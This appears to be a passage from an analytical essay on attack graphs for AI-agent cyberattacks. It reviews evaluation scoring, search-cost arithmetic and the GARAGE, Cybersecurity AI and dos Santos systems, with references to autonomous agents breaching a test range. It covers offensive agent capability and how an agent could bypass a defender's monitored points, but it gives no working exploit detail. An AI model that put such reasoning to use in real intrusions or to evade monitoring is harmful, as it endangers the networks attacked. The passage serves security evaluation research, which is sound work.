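Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving credit for conditions instead of actions. For example, "The agent controls a research machine" is true however the agent gained control. Singer and colleagues partly did this in MHBench, which defines a task as any sequence of commands that leads to a new state. But an agent can skip conditions as well as actions.

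Research is harder to credit because an agent may spend ten hours running experiments and building a tool before it gains any new access. Until then, its position in the attack graph doesn't change, so it looks the same as an agent that is stuck. The behaviour that AISI found most striking in the Astra models would therefore score nothing until it led to new access. To credit the progress sooner, an evaluator would have to read the agent's work and judge whether the idea behind it was sound.

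### When the cheapest known path is too expensive

If the estimates for the listed paths are accurate, the cheapest of them costs at least as much as the cheapest path overall, because adding paths to a list can only lower its minimum:

cheapest of all paths ≤ cheapest of the listed paths.

A graph that omits a path can lead a defender to underestimate the risk. The fictional company's cheapest listed path, through the laptop, costs $4,500. The company might conclude that nobody will spend that much to steal data worth $4,000, but an unlisted path could cost less than the data is worth.

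An attacker has to pay for the search as well, and may find nothing. Let *K* be the cost of the cheapest listed path, *s* the cost of searching for another, *q* the chance of finding one, and *c* the cost of using it once found. An attacker who searches first and falls back on the listed path if necessary pays, on average,

*s* + *q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *K*.

Searching is worthwhile if *s* < *q* × (*K* − *c*). Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of finding a path that costs $1,000 to use. The search is then worth up to 0.3 × ($4,500 − $1,000) = $1,050 to the attacker. If the search costs $200, the average cost of the attack falls from $4,500 to $3,650. If the search requires a specialist who charges $20,000, using the laptop is cheaper.

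This helps explain why a list of known paths could serve defenders well when searching for others was expensive. The list was just as incomplete then, but few attackers could afford to look beyond it. Many more can afford to now that a median run costs $168.

The measure called *k*-zero-day safety allows for unknown flaws, but not for unrecorded connections like the one through Zero Energy's router. The inability argument has a similar gap. If evaluators had tested an agent only on taking over the outward-facing machines and it had failed every time, they might have concluded that it couldn't reach the research network. That conclusion would have been wrong despite correct test results, because the router was another way in.

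### Asking a model to predict the attack

A language model might be able to add paths that people leave out. In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this for cars, which contain many small computers joined by internal networks. An attacker might enter through the entertainment system and work towards the brakes.

The researchers collected 12,786 known software flaws and 140 documents about security incidents. Language models turned these into a searchable store of components, flaws and the links between them. The system takes a description of a car's computers and connections, looks up similar cases and asks a model to draw an attack graph.

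To test the quality of the graphs, Pi and colleagues used four attacks that security researchers had documented, on a Jeep Cherokee, a Mercedes-Benz, a Nissan Leaf and a BMW i3. Three experts independently reconstructed each attack from technical papers and settled their differences by discussion. For each car, Pi's team removed that car's incident from the store and hid its make and model. Eight models then each drew ten graphs per car, 320 in all.

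A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave each graph two scores. The score for practical feasibility follows a strict rule: one invalid step voids that step and all later ones. Its largest part is

60 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of steps and each *s* is 1 for a valid step, 0.5 for a partly valid one and 0 for an invalid one or anything after it. In an attack with eight steps, a graph whose only mistake is in the last step gets 52.5 points. If the only mistake is in the fourth step it gets 22.5, and if it is in the first step it gets nothing. The judge adds up to 30 points for sound links between steps and subtracts up to 20 for impossibilities. (These parts add up to at most 90, although the paper gives results out of 100.) The other score, for knowledge, gives credit for each step the model recognises, even after a mistake.

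The three proprietary models averaged 59.0 for feasibility and 64.1 for knowledge, while the five open-weight models averaged 39.2 and 48.8. The rule can greatly reduce a model's feasibility score. GPT-5.2 had the highest score of any model on the BMW, 83.9, but scored only 40.6 on the Jeep. Nine of its ten Jeep graphs started with a common kind of network connection instead of the one the car used, so they lost credit for the steps that followed.

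The rule makes sense for a plan that somebody will carry out exactly as written, because the later steps can't happen if an early one fails. But it would be a poor way to score an agent, which can see that a step has failed and try something else. The agents on Zero Energy worked by testing guesses, some of which were presumably wrong.

The models were best at the parts of an attack that most cars share. They got the way in at least partly right 95% of the time and the final effect on the vehicle 99% of the time. They did so only 15% of the time for execution, the stage where the attacker's code starts running, because that usually depends on a particular piece of software. Scores also depended on how detailed the experts' reconstructions were. They were highest for the BMW attack, which was described in general terms such as "USB interface", and lowest for the Jeep attack, whose reconstruction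 named individual files. A model can thus predict an attack fairly well in broad categories, much like the stages of a kill chain, but much less well in the detail needed to tell whether a path exists.

Of the 320 graphs, 76.9% contained at least one invented element, such as a nonexistent flaw or protocol. The average cost of generating a graph never exceeded about 10 cents, so nearly all the expense is in having an expert check it.

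Nobody tried the predicted steps on a car. The reference attacks had really happened, but the only check on the graphs was a model's comparison with the experts' reconstructions. Two other models judged the graphs for two of the cars and ranked them in a similar order, which shows that the scores don't depend much on which model is judging. But all three models can make the same mistake about what would work. The researchers told the judge not to penalise valid alternative routes in the knowledge score, but without a car to test on, it couldn't reliably tell whether a new route would work.

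The experiment is also a limited test of invention. Pi and colleagues note that the store always contained at least three other well-documented attacks on cars, so the models could reuse known patterns. The models may also have relied on their training, since they scored about the same without access to the store. Hiding the cars' names makes it harder for a model to recall a famous attack, but the description of a car's components could still identify the car.

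### Drawing the graph from an agent's log

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, build an attack graph from what an agent has already done. Their system gives the log of the agent's actions to a language model, which picks out the important machines, services and flaws and links them into the graph. A second program uses the graph to work out where a defender should look for the attacker and which routes the attacker should prefer. The system summarizes the result in a short briefing and adds it to the agent's instructions. It repeats this cycle about every 80 tool calls.

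To check the graphs, the researchers hired two security professionals to draw their own for five exercises. The models' graphs had 6 to 15 nodes, and 70% to 90% of the nodes matched. The models were 60 to 245 times faster than the professionals and more than 140 times cheaper.

A match of this kind is weaker than it sounds, because a path needs all of its nodes. If each node of a five-node path had an independent 80% chance of appearing in the model's graph, the whole path would appear 33% of the time. The experts' graphs are also interpretations, so a mismatch doesn't show which graph is right. The system also limits the number of nodes based on the length of the log, partly to keep the model from inventing things, so a log of 200 messages gets 7 to 10 nodes however complicated the network is.

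The graph needs a number for how hard it is to get from each node to the next vulnerable one. The researchers have no success probabilities, so they combine three measures of the agent's own work: messages, tokens and money. For messages, the formula is

1 − (*m* − 1)/(*J* − 1),

where *m* is the number of messages between the two nodes and *J* is the number in the whole log. In a log of 101 messages, a flaw that the agent reached after 11 messages scores 0.9 and one that took 51 scores 0.5. A higher score therefore means less effort, although one sentence in the paper states the opposite. The money measure adds little, because the researchers estimate it from the number of tokens.

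These numbers measure how much the agent wrote before it reached a flaw. If an agent did unrelated work before an easy step, that step would look hard, and a different agent would produce different numbers for the same network. The numbers are therefore a poor substitute for the costs in a classical attack graph, which are meant to describe the step itself.

The researchers also tested the briefing in 44 runs on a cyber range with a flaw that has been public since 2014. With the briefing, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 42.9%, and the cost per success fell from $0.32 to $0.12. *GARAGE* lacks this kind of check against a working target. But with so few runs, chance could explain a gap of this size. The experiment also measured whether the advice was useful, not whether the graph was right, and a briefing that merely helped the agent keep track of its work could have had the same effect.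 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say their method rearranges what the agent has already done and doesn't invent new attacks.

### Building the graph during the attack

dos Santos gives the agent a graph to fill in as it works. The agent records each flaw, login and attack step in a database, together with what the step needs and what it produces. It can then ask the database for the shortest path to the goal, or for the next step that has become possible, instead of rereading its whole log. The idea resembles the record that Incalmo keeps, but the design uses an ordinary coding agent and an off-the-shelf database.

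The system saves the raw output behind each finding in a separate file and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. For each file, the graph stores only the hash and location. Each finding also has a confidence value and a status (confirmed, needs review or rejected), and the database excludes unproven findings when it searches for paths. If the graph is damaged, the agent can rebuild it from the files.

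A hash proves that the saved output hasn't changed since the system stored it, but not that the agent interpreted it correctly. If the agent misreads a failed login as a successful one and marks it as confirmed, the path will be false even though the evidence is intact.

In the paper's demonstration, dos Santos loaded an invented attack on a synthetic network into the database. A query returned an eight-step path and cut the text a model would have to read by roughly 98%, figures he presents as illustrations from single runs. He actually ran the queries, so the demonstration shows that the database can find a path through correctly recorded steps. It doesn't show that an agent would record the steps correctly, which he leaves out of scope, or that an agent with the graph would complete more attacks.

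He also argues that a graph makes linking steps a reliable database operation. This is true of steps already in the database, but on Zero Energy the agents had to discover how the hardened services could fail before there was a step to record.

### Predicting an attack and describing one

An attack graph drawn before an attack is a prediction, and it is wrong if it includes a path that doesn't work or omits one that does. A graph drawn from an agent's log is a description, which is wrong only if it misstates what the agent did. *GARAGE* produces predictions. The graphs in Mayoral-Vilches et al. and dos Santos begin as descriptions, but both systems also use them to advise the agent on what to do next.

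Somebody has to try a predicted step to check it, as AEGIS did when it ran each exploit on its target before adding it to the graph. An evaluator can check a description of a past attack by comparing it with the log or repeating the attack.

A graph of an agent's attack can be accurate and still be a bad guide to what the agent would do after a repair. Suppose an agent breaks into the fictional company through the web server. The graph accurately shows the three steps of this attack, and repairing the server would cut the only path in it. The route through the laptop would still be open, but it isn't in the graph because the agent never needed it. Similarly, AISI could learn from a complete record of the successful runs on Zero Energy which weaknesses to repair, but not whether the agents would then find another way in. To find that out, AISI would have to make the repairs and run the agents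 again.

The cost of an attack also changes once somebody has described it. GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 covered the search and its dead ends as well as the final route. An attacker who already had the route could probably repeat the attack for less.

An attack graph can describe known routes correctly and still give a wrong prediction if an agent finds another one. In an example from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the graph has five routes. The program calculates that the defender should put 67% of the available effort into watching for movement between machines and 33% into watching the database, leaving the web server and the other early stages unwatched. By its calculation, the attacker then has at most a 3.53% chance of success on any of the five routes. One of them runs from the web server through a file upload to a second machine and then to full control. An agent that found a way to go straight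 from the file upload to full control would avoid both watched points, and the 3.53% limit wouldn't apply to it.
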